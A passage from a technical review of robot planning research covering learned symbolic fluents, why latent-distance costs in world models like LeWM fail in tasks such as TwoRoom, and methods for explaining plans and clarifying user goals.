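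Another approach is to choose fluents from which a network can reconstruct the observation. This favours fluents that describe whatever takes up much of the image, such as the colour of the table, even if it is irrelevant to the task. Li, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning*, argue that such objectives make learning easier and planning harder. They compared their system with a reconstruction-based method in six simulated environments. On tasks with more objects than in training, the reconstruction method solved 34.8% in one environment and at most 1.2% in the others, while theirs solved 53.2% to 93.2%. The two systems also chose actions differently, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the fluents alone.

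When fluents are scored by planning effort, a set that is good for one planner can be bad for another. When Silver and colleagues changed the rule of thumb that guides the symbolic search, the system invented slightly different fluents for stacking blocks. These seemingly unimportant differences substantially affected planning speed.

### Learning fluents from shapes and images

The simple grammar of Silver and colleagues can't define a fluent such as "this screwdriver fits this screw" from a cloud of measured points. Li and colleagues use a neural network for each fluent instead. Nobody labels when the fluent is true, so the system guesses whether each action makes it true, makes it false or leaves it unchanged. The system then trains the network so that its outputs on the demonstrations match these guessed effects.

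A bad guess leads to contradictions. For example, the system might guess that looking at an object and grasping it both make the fluent true. In the demonstrations, the robot grasps an object straight after looking at it. Between the two actions, the fluent would have to be true because the robot has just looked, and false because the grasp is about to make it true. The network can't learn both, and its high error leads the system to try other guesses. This guidance matters because ten actions allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible guesses. The system then uses the planning score of Silver and colleagues to choose among the fluents it has learned.

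Averaged over the six environments, the system solved 77% of tasks with more objects than in training. On a real four-legged robot with an arm, it scored 0.78 and 0.55 on two tasks, close to the 0.83 and 0.59 of a planner an expert had built by hand. The system also used the fluents to check whether each movement had worked. In one simulated environment, success fell from 88.4% to 1.4% when the robot followed its symbolic plan without these checks.

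In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model to propose fluents from images of a person doing a task. The same model later labels each fluent true or false from the robot's camera images. It proposed over 100 fluents in most environments, and when the researchers kept them all, the robot failed completely because it learned rules that fitted only the demonstrations. Keeping only a few, chosen by planning effort, solved this problem. The system produced a correct plan in all 15 real-world tests of clearing and wiping a table, after six demonstrations, and in 10 of 15 tests of using a juicer, after ten. A vision-language model that planned directly from the demonstrations produced correct plans in 11 and 5 of these tests, respectively. All the system's real-world failures came from labelling fluents incorrectly, so its choice of fluents was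 apparently adequate.

*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas. A language model proposes how actions affect a fluent, a neural network tests the proposal on the demonstrations, and the language model uses the resulting error to make a new proposal. This cut the learning time for a tool-matching task from about 12.5 hours with Li and colleagues' method to 3.3 hours, and both methods had a 100% success rate. In tests with real images, the new system planned correctly for 92% of unseen table-cleaning tasks and 98% of unseen tasks that involved retrieving objects from clutter. GPT-4o, planning directly without examples, was correct in only 4% and 14.7% of those tasks, respectively. The new system took 2.35 seconds to plan from an image, compared with 4.02 seconds for GPT-4o.

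The language model contributed mostly speed. Before wiping the table, the robot has to make sure that no toys are left on it. Removing a toy changes "no toys on the table" only if it is the last one, and the earlier method couldn't handle fluents that an action changes only some of the time. Wang and colleagues calculate these fluents after each action from simpler ones, such as "this toy is on the table". When they added this step to the earlier method, it reached 90% and 96% on the same two sets of unseen tasks, almost as good as the new system.

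### Changes that happen without the robot

In all of these systems, only the robot's own actions change the world. With *ExoPredicator*, Liang and colleagues tested a robot that also learns about processes such as a jug filling under a tap, including how long they take. It started with one or two demonstrations and then practised. The researchers compared its learned fluents and processes with ones they had written by hand, using 50 new tasks in each of five simulated environments:

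| Environment | Learned | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Making coffee | 99.3%, 0.9 s | 99.3%, 0.6 s |
| Watering plants | 93.3%, 0.9 s | 92.0%, 0.6 s |
| Boiling water | 92.7%, 12.2 s | 100%, 15.5 s |
| Toppling dominoes | 98.7%, 21.3 s | 97.3%, 31.7 s |
| Steering a ball with fans | 97.3%, 58.2 s | 97.3%, 16.1 s |

In the fan environment, both descriptions led to the same success rate, but planning took more than three times as long with the learned one. In the boiling task, the robot learned that water spills when there is no jug under the tap, but not that it also spills when the jug is full.

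With only its initial fluents and no learning, the robot solved 62% of the domino tasks and none of the other kinds of task. The 62% overstates how well it could plan, because some domino tasks were impossible and counted as solved if the robot said so, and it called most tasks impossible.

### What people still have to supply

These systems invent only part of the description. People still provide the object types, the fluents used to state the goal, and most of the robot's skills, such as picking and placing. Athalye and colleagues also write a description of each object in the scene. In Li's and Wang's systems, people must also supply the fluents that never change during a task, such as an object's size. In Silver's, Li's and Wang's simulations, the demonstrations came from planners that used handwritten fluents, so people had already found a workable description of each simulated task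 before the system invented its own.

The systems also take the goal as given and choose fluents that help the robot reach it, and these fluents may not capture everything its owner cares about. Suppose she always carries her mug around the laptop. If the detour adds a step to her demonstrations, Silver and colleagues' formula treats the direct route as probably impossible, and the robot might learn her preference as though the laptop physically blocked the way. If the detour is only a different path within the same step, the plan has the same length either way, so inventing a fluent for the detour would not improve the score.

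## Why can planning fail in a latent space that predicts accurately?

Some robots plan without fluents. They learn a world model from recorded images and actions, and a person sets the goal with a picture, such as one of the mug on its coaster. The robot then looks for actions that its world model predicts will bring its camera image close to that picture in the latent space. This avoids having to choose fluents or teach a reward, but it makes latent distance the whole objective. Distances between ready-made embeddings already proved a poor guide to what people prefer. They can also misrepresent how far the robot is from its goal, even if its world model predicts every step exactly.

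### How the planner searches

Most of the studies below use LeWorldModel (LeWM), which Lucas Maes and colleagues released in 2026. Its encoder φ turns an image into an embedding of 192 numbers. Its predictor p estimates the next embedding from recent embeddings and actions. To evaluate a sequence of actions, the planner applies p again and again until it has an embedding ẑ for the end of the sequence. It compares this with the embedding of the goal picture, z_g:

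cost = ‖ẑ − z_g‖²

A planning objective that scores only the final state gives a path carrying coffee over a laptop the same score as one going around it, if both end in the same place.

The usual way to find a cheap sequence is the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). With the settings that most of these studies share, it works like this:

1. Start with a bell curve for every number in the action sequence, centred on zero.
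2. Draw 300 random sequences from these curves and predict where each would end.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Shift and narrow the curves to match those 30.
5. After 30 rounds of steps 2 to 4, carry out the average of the last 30 sequences, take a new picture and plan again.

One plan therefore involves 9,000 imagined sequences, each covering 25 small movements. If the goal is 100 movements away, none of the sequences can reach it. The planner then has to use the cost to pick the end point that is furthest along the way to the goal, so the cost has to estimate the cost-to-go.

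### Exact predictions do not fix distances

Training a model to predict accurately does not guarantee that planning with it will work. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) proves that two world models can predict equally well but differ on which of two goals is nearer.

Call a model exact if p(φ(s), a) = φ(T(s, a)) for every state s and action a, where T(s, a) is the state that really follows. Take any exact model and any invertible matrix A, and define a new encoder and predictor:

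φ_A(s) = Aφ(s)

p_A(z, a) = A p(A⁻¹z, a)

The new predictor converts an embedding back to the old coordinates, makes the old prediction and converts the result. So

p_A(φ_A(s), a) = A p(A⁻¹Aφ(s), a) = A p(φ(s), a) = Aφ(T(s, a)) = φ_A(T(s, a))

and the new model is exact too, over one step or a hundred.

The distances do change. Suppose the current state is at the origin and there are goals at (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first goal is nearer, at distance 1 rather than 2. If A stretches the first axis fourfold, the goals move to (4, 0) and (0, 2), and the second is nearer. Similarly, if the goal is at the origin and two plans end at these points, the planner chooses the first plan under the original model and the second under the stretched one.

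If two goals lie in different directions from the current state, an invertible matrix can make either one closer than the other by as large a factor as you like. The matrix maps the two directions to separate axes and stretches one axis by a factor R, which makes the ratio of the distances R or 1/R, depending on which axis it stretches.

Sommer and Schilling point out that the theorem doesn't mean latent distance is always a bad planning objective. It also covers only exact models. With an imperfect model, stretching an axis magnifies the errors along it, so some scales give a lower training loss than others. Which scales do so depends on how predictable each coordinate is, which needn't be related to distance from the goal. LeWM's training also pushes the embeddings towards a round cloud with equal spread in every direction. A perfectly round cloud would rule out stretching a single axis,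 but the space could still bend.

Another difficulty is that the distance between two states is the same in both directions, but the number of steps often isn't. A robot can knock a mug off a desk in one movement but may have no way of getting it back, and no symmetric distance can represent both facts.

### Two rooms and a doorway

In TwoRoom, one of the simplest tasks for planning from images, a dot has to move from one room to another through a doorway, and its position determines the whole picture. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested LeWM on 300 pairs of start and goal pictures at each of three distances, always with a wall between the start and the goal. LeWM reached 91% of the goals that were 25 steps away, 66% at 50 steps and 27% at 75. In every failure, the dot got stuck in one area.

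To find out why, the researchers placed the dot at every position on a fine grid and calculated the cost. It dipped around the goal, as it should, but also in distant places such as a corner of the starting room and a pocket beside the doorway. For one goal they examined closely, the cost correctly ranked most positions within 12 pixels of the goal (rank correlation 0.91), but over the whole arena its correlation with the length of the real path was −0.17.

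Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found the same thing in a separately trained copy of LeWM. Across 7,140 pairs of positions, latent distance had a correlation of only 0.426 with true distance. Latent distance stopped rising once the true distance reached about 80 units and fell slightly beyond 120, so a planner minimising it could move away from a distant goal. Of 37 failed attempts at goals 100 steps away, 26 ended farther from the goal than they started.

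The embedding retained the dot's position. A linear map from the embedding recovered it with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be perfect) and an average error of less than two units. The embedding would therefore score almost perfectly on a measure of alignment that uses a linear map.

You et al. suggest that the failure occurs because the embeddings lie near a thin, curved sheet inside the 192-dimensional space. On a curved sheet, two points can get closer in a straight line while the path between them along the sheet gets longer. For example, suppose a path follows most of a circle of radius 1. Someone who has walked halfway round the circle has covered 3.14 and is 2 from the start in a straight line. Three quarters of the way round, they have covered 4.71 but are only 1.41 from the start. The evidence for a sheet comes from techniques for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Those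 that use only each point's nearest neighbours recovered the layout of the two rooms, while those based on straight-line distances folded the rooms on top of themselves.

### Measuring along the sheet

If only short distances are reliable, a planner can add up many short ones. You and colleagues embed 5,000 pictures from the training data and link two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. Let D(i, j) be the length of the shortest route through these links from picture i to picture j. The new cost of ending at ẑ is

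cost = min over i, j of [‖ẑ − vᵢ‖ + D(i, j) + ‖vⱼ − z_g‖]

where vᵢ is one of the four stored embeddings nearest to ẑ, and vⱼ is one of the four nearest to the goal. If ẑ and the goal are already neighbours, the planner uses the straight line between them. The encoder, predictor and search stay exactly as they were.

One could object that the stored pictures help for a different reason, by keeping the planner away from strange embeddings that the predictor gets wrong. The researchers therefore tested a version with the same stored pictures that replaced D(i, j) with the straight-line distance. These are the success rates in TwoRoom:

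| Steps to the goal | Straight line | Stored pictures, straight line between them | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91.4% | 86.6% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 65.9% | 69.0% | 100% |
| 75 | 27.3% | 41.3% | 94.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the route. Searching four times as many candidate sequences with the original cost function added only 3.2 points at most.

The method depends on each link staying on one side of the wall. In one repetition with a newly trained model, two links crossed it, and the planner solved only 16% of the problems whose shortest route used those links, compared with 96% of the others. Linking each picture to 60 neighbours instead of 15 caused similar trouble, and success at 75 steps fell from 96% to 45% on the pairs tested.

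### Proximity and reachability

Singh replaced the cost in two other ways and left the model alone. One cost uses the linear map to decode the dot's position and measures the distance between positions. The other is a small network that learns to predict how many frames apart two pictures were in the recordings, without ever receiving a position. Fifty attempts at goals 100 steps away gave these results:

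| Cost | Correlation with straight-line distance in the room | Cost across the wall, relative to the same distance within a room | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 0.43 | 0.96 | 26% |
| Decoded position | 0.99 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Predicted frames | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% |

The most accurate measure of distance was not the best cost function for planning. A planner needs to know how reachable a goal is, and distance is a good substitute for that only in open space. Two points on either side of a wall are close together, but getting from one to the other takes a detour, and only the frame-counting network assigned a higher cost to reflect it.

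The ranking changed when Singh repeated the test with the original developers' weights. Planning with latent distance reached 14% of the goals, with decoded position 70%, and with the frame-counting network only 34%. Singh attributes the network's result to a mismatch between training and use, because it learned from embeddings of real pictures but the planner applies it to embeddings generated by the predictor. This mismatch made the network's estimates 3% worse in Singh's own copy of LeWM and 74% worse with the original weights. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the 34% comes from a version also trained on generated embeddings, which had cut the loss of accuracy to 11%. With the original weights, the shortest-route cost of You and colleagues reached 95% of goals 75 steps away, so a cost that accounts for the wall can work there.

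Sommer and Schilling's results are also mixed. They train a *critic*, a network that estimates the number of steps remaining and can give different estimates for the two directions between a pair of states. On TwoRoom goals 100 steps away, replacing latent distance with the critic raised CEM's success rate from 13% to 73% with LeWM, but lowered it from 52% to 49% with PLDM, another latent world model. The search method must have been at least part of the problem with PLDM, because success was 94% when a learned planner used the critic instead of CEM. On Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, the critic made CEM worse with both models. With LeWM and a strict definition of success, the rate fell from 80% to 63%. Latent distance was already a good guide over the short distances in that test, and the critic added errors.

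Walls may be less special as obstacles than all this suggests. In a preregistered experiment in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), Singh compared 110 pairs of TwoRoom goals matched by distance, one across the wall and one in the same room. The planner did much worse on the goals across the wall. This effect disappeared with a different set of trained weights, and also with a change in how the planner ran the model. Latent distance can be just as uninformative within a room as across a wall.

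Singh also compared four trained copies of LeWM. Copies whose latent distances tracked true distances more closely reached a larger share of distant goals, ranging from 14% to 80%. The figures only partly support Singh's further claim that copies with less accurate predictions planned more successfully. The copy with the largest known prediction error did best, but the most accurate copy came third, ahead of a less accurate one that reached 14% of the goals. The copies also differed in several training settings.

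### Straightening the paths

All of these repairs leave the embedding as it is. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, instead train the encoder so that paths through the latent space bend less. For three successive embeddings, they compare the direction of the first movement, v = z₂ − z₁, with that of the next, v′ = z₃ − z₂, and add a penalty to the prediction loss:

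loss = prediction error + λ(1 − cos(v, v′))

If the embeddings are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the path is straight and the penalty is zero. If the third embedding is (1, 1) instead, the path turns 90 degrees and the penalty is λ. Along a straight path, the straight-line distance equals the path's length.

Straightening should also make the search easier. Instead of trying random sequences, as CEM does, a planner can improve a single sequence by gradient descent. This is fast if the cost function is shaped like a round bowl and slow if it is shaped like a long, narrow valley. The *condition number* κ is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest, so it is 1 for a round bowl and large for a narrow valley.

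Wang and colleagues bound κ for a simplified model with linear dynamics, z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t. After K steps the model ends at

z_K = Aᴷz₀ + Aᴷ⁻¹Ba₀ + … + Ba_{K−1}

so the effect of the first action passes through A another K − 1 times, while the last action doesn't pass through it at all. Let ε = ‖A − I‖ be how far A is from the identity, which leaves embeddings unchanged. For ε below 1, one application of A can stretch a direction by at most 1 + ε and shrink it to no less than 1 − ε of its length. Curvature depends on the square of these factors, which gives

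κ ≤ κ(B)² × ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))^(2(K−1))

where κ(B) describes how unevenly actions move the embedding. Suppose they move it evenly, so κ(B) = 1, and the plan has 25 steps. At ε = 0.01 the bound is about 2.6, which is close to a round bowl. At ε = 0.1 it is about 15,000, which allows a valley more than 100 times as long as it is wide.

A high bound does not mean the problem is hard, though. If each step turns the embedding by 0.1 radians round a circle without stretching it, ε is about 0.1 but the true condition number is 1. The theorem guarantees an easy search when paths are nearly straight, but does not establish what happens when they curve. It also assumes that an action has as many independent numbers as an embedding, whereas the actions of the dot in a maze have only two. Plans in the main experiments needed only five predictions, each covering five small movements. With K = 5, the two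 bounds are about 1.2 and 5, a much smaller difference.

The goal was at most 25 movements away. The baseline planned with the frozen features of DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabelled photographs. The other two versions compressed those features with a small trainable network, one with the straightening penalty and one without. The first figure in each cell is the success rate when the planner made one plan and carried it out without revising it, and the figure in brackets is the rate when it replanned along the way. All the planners used gradient descent.

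| Task | Frozen features | Compressed | Compressed and straightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms with a door | 53% (77%) | 80% (91%) | 91% (100%) |
| U-shaped maze | 35% (81%) | 44% (81%) | 94% (100%) |
| Larger maze | 41% (77%) | 72% (97%) | 83% (99%) |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 56% (66%) | 70% (79%) | 77% (85%) |

Compressing the features produced much of the gain in three of the tasks. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because learning to predict straightens paths a little on its own. The penalty made the largest difference in the U-shaped maze, where compression alone helped least.

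Straightening helped CEM less than it helped gradient descent. With a single open-loop plan, CEM's success rate in the U-shaped maze was 88% with frozen features and 94% with straightened ones. In the larger maze, straightening the compressed features lowered it from 93% to 87%. Gradient descent therefore gained from something besides better distances, presumably a smoother cost function.

Wang and colleagues also built a maze in which touching the right wall instantly moves the agent to the left side. After straightening, latent distances came much closer to the true number of steps, even though the two sides look far apart in the picture. The distances are still symmetric, so they can't represent a shortcut that works in only one direction.

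### Three causes of failure

A plan can fail because the embedding lacks some information, because it has the information but arranges it badly, or because the predictor is wrong, and each problem needs a different fix.

**Predictions can be perfect even when the embedding lacks information that planning needs.** An encoder that gives every image the same embedding makes prediction trivial and planning impossible, so training methods for latent world models include measures to prevent this. Milder cases are harder to spot. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) draws on older theory to argue that a state can keep everything needed to predict future observations while discarding distinctions that affect which action is best. In practice, for example, a single image of the swinging Reacher arm doesn't show its speed, and rearranging that image's embedding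 can't recover it. Sommer and Schilling therefore gave their cost function two successive frames, and You and colleagues started every test with the arm at rest.

**An embedding can contain information that hardly affects its distances.** Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, prove that a linear map can recover the state perfectly from an embedding whose distances have almost no correlation with distances between states. For example, suppose two of 192 coordinates hold an object's position and the other 190 hold unrelated details. If all of them vary equally, the correlation between squared distances in the embedding and squared distances in position is about 0.10. If the position coordinates vary a tenth as much as the rest, it is 0.001. A decoder can multiply those two coordinates by ten, but the planner's cost sums the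 squared differences in all 192 without rescaling them.

Hu and colleagues then trained LeWM with an extra term that rewards a correlation between latent distances and distances between true states, which they took from the simulator. As a control, they used the same information to train a version whose embedding only had to make the state easy to decode. These are average success rates over a range of search budgets, with an improved form of CEM:

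| Task | LeWM | State easier to decode | Distances match the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| Reacher | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Moving a cube | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| TwoRoom | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| Point in a maze | 80.9% | 78.7% | 83.4% |

Matching the distances helped in every task. It beat the control clearly in TwoRoom and by a few points in three other tasks, but the control was slightly ahead in the block task. This is good evidence that arrangement matters separately from content. However, the method needs someone to choose the relevant state variables and measure them during training.

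**The predictor can be wrong about actions the planner considers.** As with invented fluents, a model can fit the recorded data well and still be wrong about actions missing from that data. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that a planner needs the model to rank such actions correctly. When Sommer and Schilling tested a robot arm that had to pick up a cube, LeWM sometimes predicted that a missed grasp would still attach the cube to the arm, and their planner exploited the mistake. Retraining the world model on the planner's attempts, including its failures, and then retraining the planner raised success from 93% to 95% with LeWM and from 85% to 93% with PLDM.

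Large prediction errors are sometimes harmless. In *VPFlow* (2026), a model planned successfully even though its predicted embeddings were far off. It had been trained to predict how close it would be to the goal, and it only needed to be accurate about the part of the future that affected its choice.

### Planning with perfect predictions

One way to separate these causes is to remove prediction error completely. You and colleagues replaced LeWM's predictor with the simulator itself. For every candidate sequence, the simulator carried out the actions, and the usual encoder embedded the resulting picture. This is too slow for normal use, so they tested 100 pairs per setting, once each. The table gives some of the success rates:

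| Task and steps to the goal | Straight line, learned predictor | Straight line, exact predictor | Shortest route, learned predictor | Shortest route, exact predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 75 | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Moving a cube, 100 | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, 50 | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, 100 | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

In TwoRoom, the arrangement of the embedding caused nearly all the failures. Exact predictions made the straight-line planner slightly worse at 25, 50 and 75 steps. At 25 steps, it solved 11 pairs with the learned predictor that it failed with the exact one. In each of these failures, the planner stopped beside the doorway, about 50 pixels from the goal, because going further would have raised the cost before lowering it. The learned predictor probably underestimated the cost of going forward. In such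 a case, improving the world model removes an error that was helping the planner.

With the cube, the two problems compound. The better cost alone adds 19 points and the better predictor alone adds 7, but together they add 43. Predicting outcomes correctly helps the robot little if its cost doesn't reflect which ones are closer to the goal.

The 26% of failures with the cube that remain after both repairs are harder to attribute. Because the test keeps the same encoder, they could come from missing information, errors in the shortest routes or the search. You et al. suspect that contact is the cause. A gripper can lift a cube once it has closed on it but not from a few millimetres away, yet the two pictures are almost identical. If their embeddings are also close together, a graph that links neighbouring embeddings treats the two states as nearly the same.

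### Beyond mazes and blocks

Planning can also fail with exact predictions in a larger set of tasks. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports tests on 16 tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, using embeddings from much bigger video networks. Even with the real simulator as the predictor, planning failed when the target was beyond the planner's five-step search. Searching five steps ahead would be enough to follow the shortest route to any goal if the cost were the true number of remaining steps.

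*Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) makes the same point with a constructed problem in which every prediction is exact and every search finds the best short plan, but the planner never moves. This could happen to an agent pressed against a wall with the goal directly on the other side, if every short detour took it farther from the goal. A series of nearby targets along a feasible route solves the constructed problem without changing the model. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) takes its nearby targets from routes in the training recordings. It also describes a problem that can't occur in TwoRoom, which contains only a dot. In all nine Meta-World tasks that it measured, latent distance depended far more on the robot's arm than on the object the arm was supposed to move, so a planner could get the arm into the right pose and leave the object where it was.

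Latent distance is therefore reliable only at close range across several encoders and many simulated tasks. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) likewise found that it levelled off in TwoRoom for three world models. How much the repairs help is much less certain outside mazes. Shortest routes nearly solved TwoRoom and Reacher, where movement is smooth, but reached only 28% of the farthest goals when pushing a block. You et al. drew their starts and goals from episodes that LeWM had trained on, so every goal was a state already in the recordings. A household robot would often receive a goal picture unlike anything in its recordings, so it would have no nearby stored pictures to link the goal to.

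## When can people not read a plan or an objective?

You et al. had to plot LeWM's planning cost at every point on a fine grid to find out why its planner kept getting stuck in TwoRoom. A household robot's owner can't do this, so if the robot carries the coffee by a route she didn't expect, or stops halfway, she depends on what it can show or tell her to understand why.

She may want to know what the robot is aiming at, why it chose this plan over another, or what it will do next. A robot can make one of these clear while the others stay obscure. Here is how they might look for the mug robot if it plans with fluents, and if it plans with LeWM's 192-number embeddings:

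| | Planning with fluents | Planning with embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| What is it aiming at? | The mug is on the coaster and has never been over the laptop | 192 numbers computed from a picture of the mug on the coaster |
| Why this plan? | The direct route would take the mug over the laptop | This plan has a predicted cost of 3.1, and the direct route has 3.4 |
| What will it do? | Pick up the mug, carry it round the laptop, put it on the coaster | 25 small movements, with five predicted embeddings along the way (960 numbers) |

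She can still read some of the right-hand column. If the robot has a simulator, it can play the 25 movements as a video, which may show her more about the arm's path than the symbolic plan does. She can also look at the goal picture, but it shows an open laptop, a lamp and a pen as well as the mug, and the latent distance determines how much each of them matters. She can't tell by looking whether a result with the mug on its coaster and the pen on the floor would count as reaching the goal. The reason for the choice is the hardest to read, because it is only that one number is smaller than another.

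Fluents don't guarantee a readable plan either. If no fluent records where the arm goes, "put the mug on the coaster" leaves out the part she worries about. A plan can also be too long to read even if every step is simple, as in the binary counting example. And a fluent invented as a neural network, as in Li and colleagues' system, doesn't come with a name.

### The case for a shared vocabulary

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that AI systems should take advice and give explanations in terms people already use, whatever representation they reason with internally. People could instead learn the machine's representation, but the researchers consider this a poor way to design our future. The two sides could also exchange raw material such as images, videos and recordings of movements. This can work for skills that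 people find hard to put into words, but it is very laborious when people could simply state a rule. The owner can say "keep coffee away from laptops" in a few seconds, but she may need to answer dozens of questions to convey the same rule by comparing videos.

The proposal does not change the planner, so a system can keep whatever learned representation works best and add a symbolic layer for communicating with people. To build that layer, the designer needs an initial list of concepts, which could come from users, task documents or existing software that labels objects in images. The system also has to apply each word to its data as the user would. If its classifier for "near the laptop" covers anything within 10 cm but the owner means within 30 cm, the robot could report that the mug never came near the laptop when the owner would say it did.

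The list of words will also be incomplete. A robot that lacks a word may misread a person's behaviour, much as a robot that lacks a feature misreads a person's push. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the robot should always stay somewhat uncertain about what it infers. If a system becomes more capable than people, they may have no word for its reason, and it would have to teach them the concept before it could explain itself.

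All this is a research proposal, and the evidence for it comes from separate systems that each solve part of the problem.

### Explaining a plan from outside the planner

The most complete of these systems, presented in *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), answers questions like "why didn't you do this instead?" The user proposes an alternative plan, and the system shows that it would fail or score worse than the system's own plan. The planner's model can be a neural network or a simulator, as long as the system can try out actions in it.

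First, the system needs the user's concepts. Each is a statement that is true or false in any state, such as "the laptop is closed", and a classifier learns to recognise it from positive and negative examples. Suppose the owner asks why the robot didn't carry the mug straight across the desk. The model treats coffee over an open laptop as a failure, so the system looks for a precondition that was missing. It starts with every concept that was false at the point of failure. It then samples nearby states in which the same action works, and rules out any concept that is false in one of them:

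| | Laptop closed | Lamp on | Owner seated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her proposed crossing, which fails | No | No | No |
| A sampled crossing that works | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another that works | Yes | No | Yes |

The second row rules out "owner seated" and the third rules out "lamp on", so the robot can answer that it can carry coffee across only when the laptop is closed. If every concept is ruled out, the vocabulary lacks the one that matters, and the system can request more concepts.

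If the person's plan would work but cost more than the agent's, the system looks for concepts that explain the cost. For each set of concepts, it finds the lowest cost of an action in any sampled state where they all hold. In a modified version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, attacking a skull to the player's left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20, which is enough to explain why the agent didn't attack.

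A concept can survive the search by luck, so the system also calculates how confident it should be. Let q be how often the concept is true in general. If the system starts with even odds, the concepts are independent and the classifiers make no mistakes, then after n working states in which the concept was true,

P(the concept is a precondition) = 1 / (1 + qⁿ)

Ten states raise the probability to 0.999 when q = 0.5, but only to 0.63 when q = 0.95, because a concept that common would probably have been true in most of those states anyway. In the experiments, the search always found the correct explanation, but its confidence was only 0.51 for one very common concept. Concepts that usually occur together are also hard to tell apart. If the laptop's screen is dark whenever the lid is closed, "the screen is dark" passes every test that "the lid is closed" passes.

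Sreedharan and colleagues tested the explanations on graduate students. Nineteen of the 20 participants preferred being told which precondition was missing to being told only which step had failed. In a similar test of costs, 16 of 20 preferred an explanation that used concepts to a list of what each step cost. Participants did not find the explanations complete, rating their completeness 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5 on average.

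In another study, students had three minutes to solve a puzzle that required turning on a switch before pushing a box. After a mistake, one group read which precondition was missing. The other saw a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of the image that matter most to a trained agent. The maps always highlighted the switch, but the students who saw them took 134 seconds and 53 steps on average, compared with 44 seconds and 36 steps for those who read the precondition. Reading the missing precondition apparently helped students much more than seeing where to look.

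The students learned a rule of the puzzle, though, not how an agent makes decisions. The method assumes that the planner reasons correctly with its model, so that "your plan would fail" is the actual reason the planner rejected it. This assumption is false for a planner that stops beside a doorway because its latent distance would rise. If someone suggests going through the door, the suggestion will work in the simulator, and the system will have no objection to give. The researchers note that it could then adopt the user's plan, which would get the dot to its goal without revealing what was wrong with the cost.

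Building the vocabulary also took more work than an owner is likely to do. Students described the concepts for the box puzzles, but scripts generated the training examples, typically about 600 positive examples per concept for Montezuma's Revenge and around 200 for the puzzles.

### A readable goal that still misses what she meant

A robot can carry out its plan correctly and still disappoint a person, even when both describe states with the same fluents. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, attribute this to differences between what the person believes about the robot and what is true of it.

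In their example, a user asks a robot for tea. The shortest plan uses poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, but she wanted good ones and didn't think to mention it. She also suggests that the robot fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

Let T(π, I, D) be the set of fluents that are true after plan π, if it begins in state I and actions work as model D describes. The robot has a start state I_R and a model D_R, while she believes in I_H and D_H. She states a goal G, but her full goal is G\*. Her stated goal is misaligned if some plan π satisfies

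T(π, I_R, D_R) ⊇ G but T(π, I_R, D_R) ⊉ G\*

so the robot could do everything she said and still miss something she wanted.

Her suggested plan π_H is useful even though the robot can't follow it. She believes that it achieves everything she wants, which puts limits on her full goal:

G ⊆ G\* ⊆ T(π_H, I_H, D_H)

The robot only has to find out which of the fluents in the right-hand set she cares about. It shouldn't ask "is that all you want?", because she would say yes without thinking to specify that tea needs water. But she can easily answer a question about one fluent, such as whether she would mind tea made without water.

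To choose its questions, the robot considers why she suggested such a long plan. For each fluent f, it finds the shortest plan that would achieve both her stated goal and f if her beliefs were true. The closer this is to the length of her own plan, the more likely it is that f is part of her goal:

P(f is in G\*) ∝ exp(−β × |length of her plan − length of that shortest plan|)

With β = 1, the tea example might work out like this:

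| Fluent | Shortest plan for tea and this fluent | Difference from her five steps | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tea is made from good leaves | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot has climbed the ladder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The ladder is by the cupboard | 4 | 1 | 0.37 |
| The kettle is hot | 2 | 3 | 0.05 |

The robot can't tell from the calculation whether she wants good leaves or just likes ladders, so it has to ask. It prioritises questions that could settle whether her goal is possible. It stops asking when she confirms that she wants something it can't achieve, or when it finds a plan that achieves everything she has confirmed and everything it hasn't asked about. Once she says she doesn't care about the ladder, it can look for its own way to get the good leaves. Over ten runs of this example, it asked 4.2 questions on average and never more than eight.

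Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the robot on 25 standard planning problems, with a simulated person who held false beliefs about the robot's actions but answered every question correctly. In 13 problems, the robot asked nothing because it could produce the entire final state the person expected. In the other 12, it asked about 63% as many questions as it would have if it had asked about every fluent. One problem still took 29 questions on average, which few owners would tolerate.

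The method also assumes that the robot knows what she believes about it. Because the method evaluates plans by their final state, it would account for her concern about the laptop only if a fluent recorded where the mug had been.

### Putting names on a learned reward
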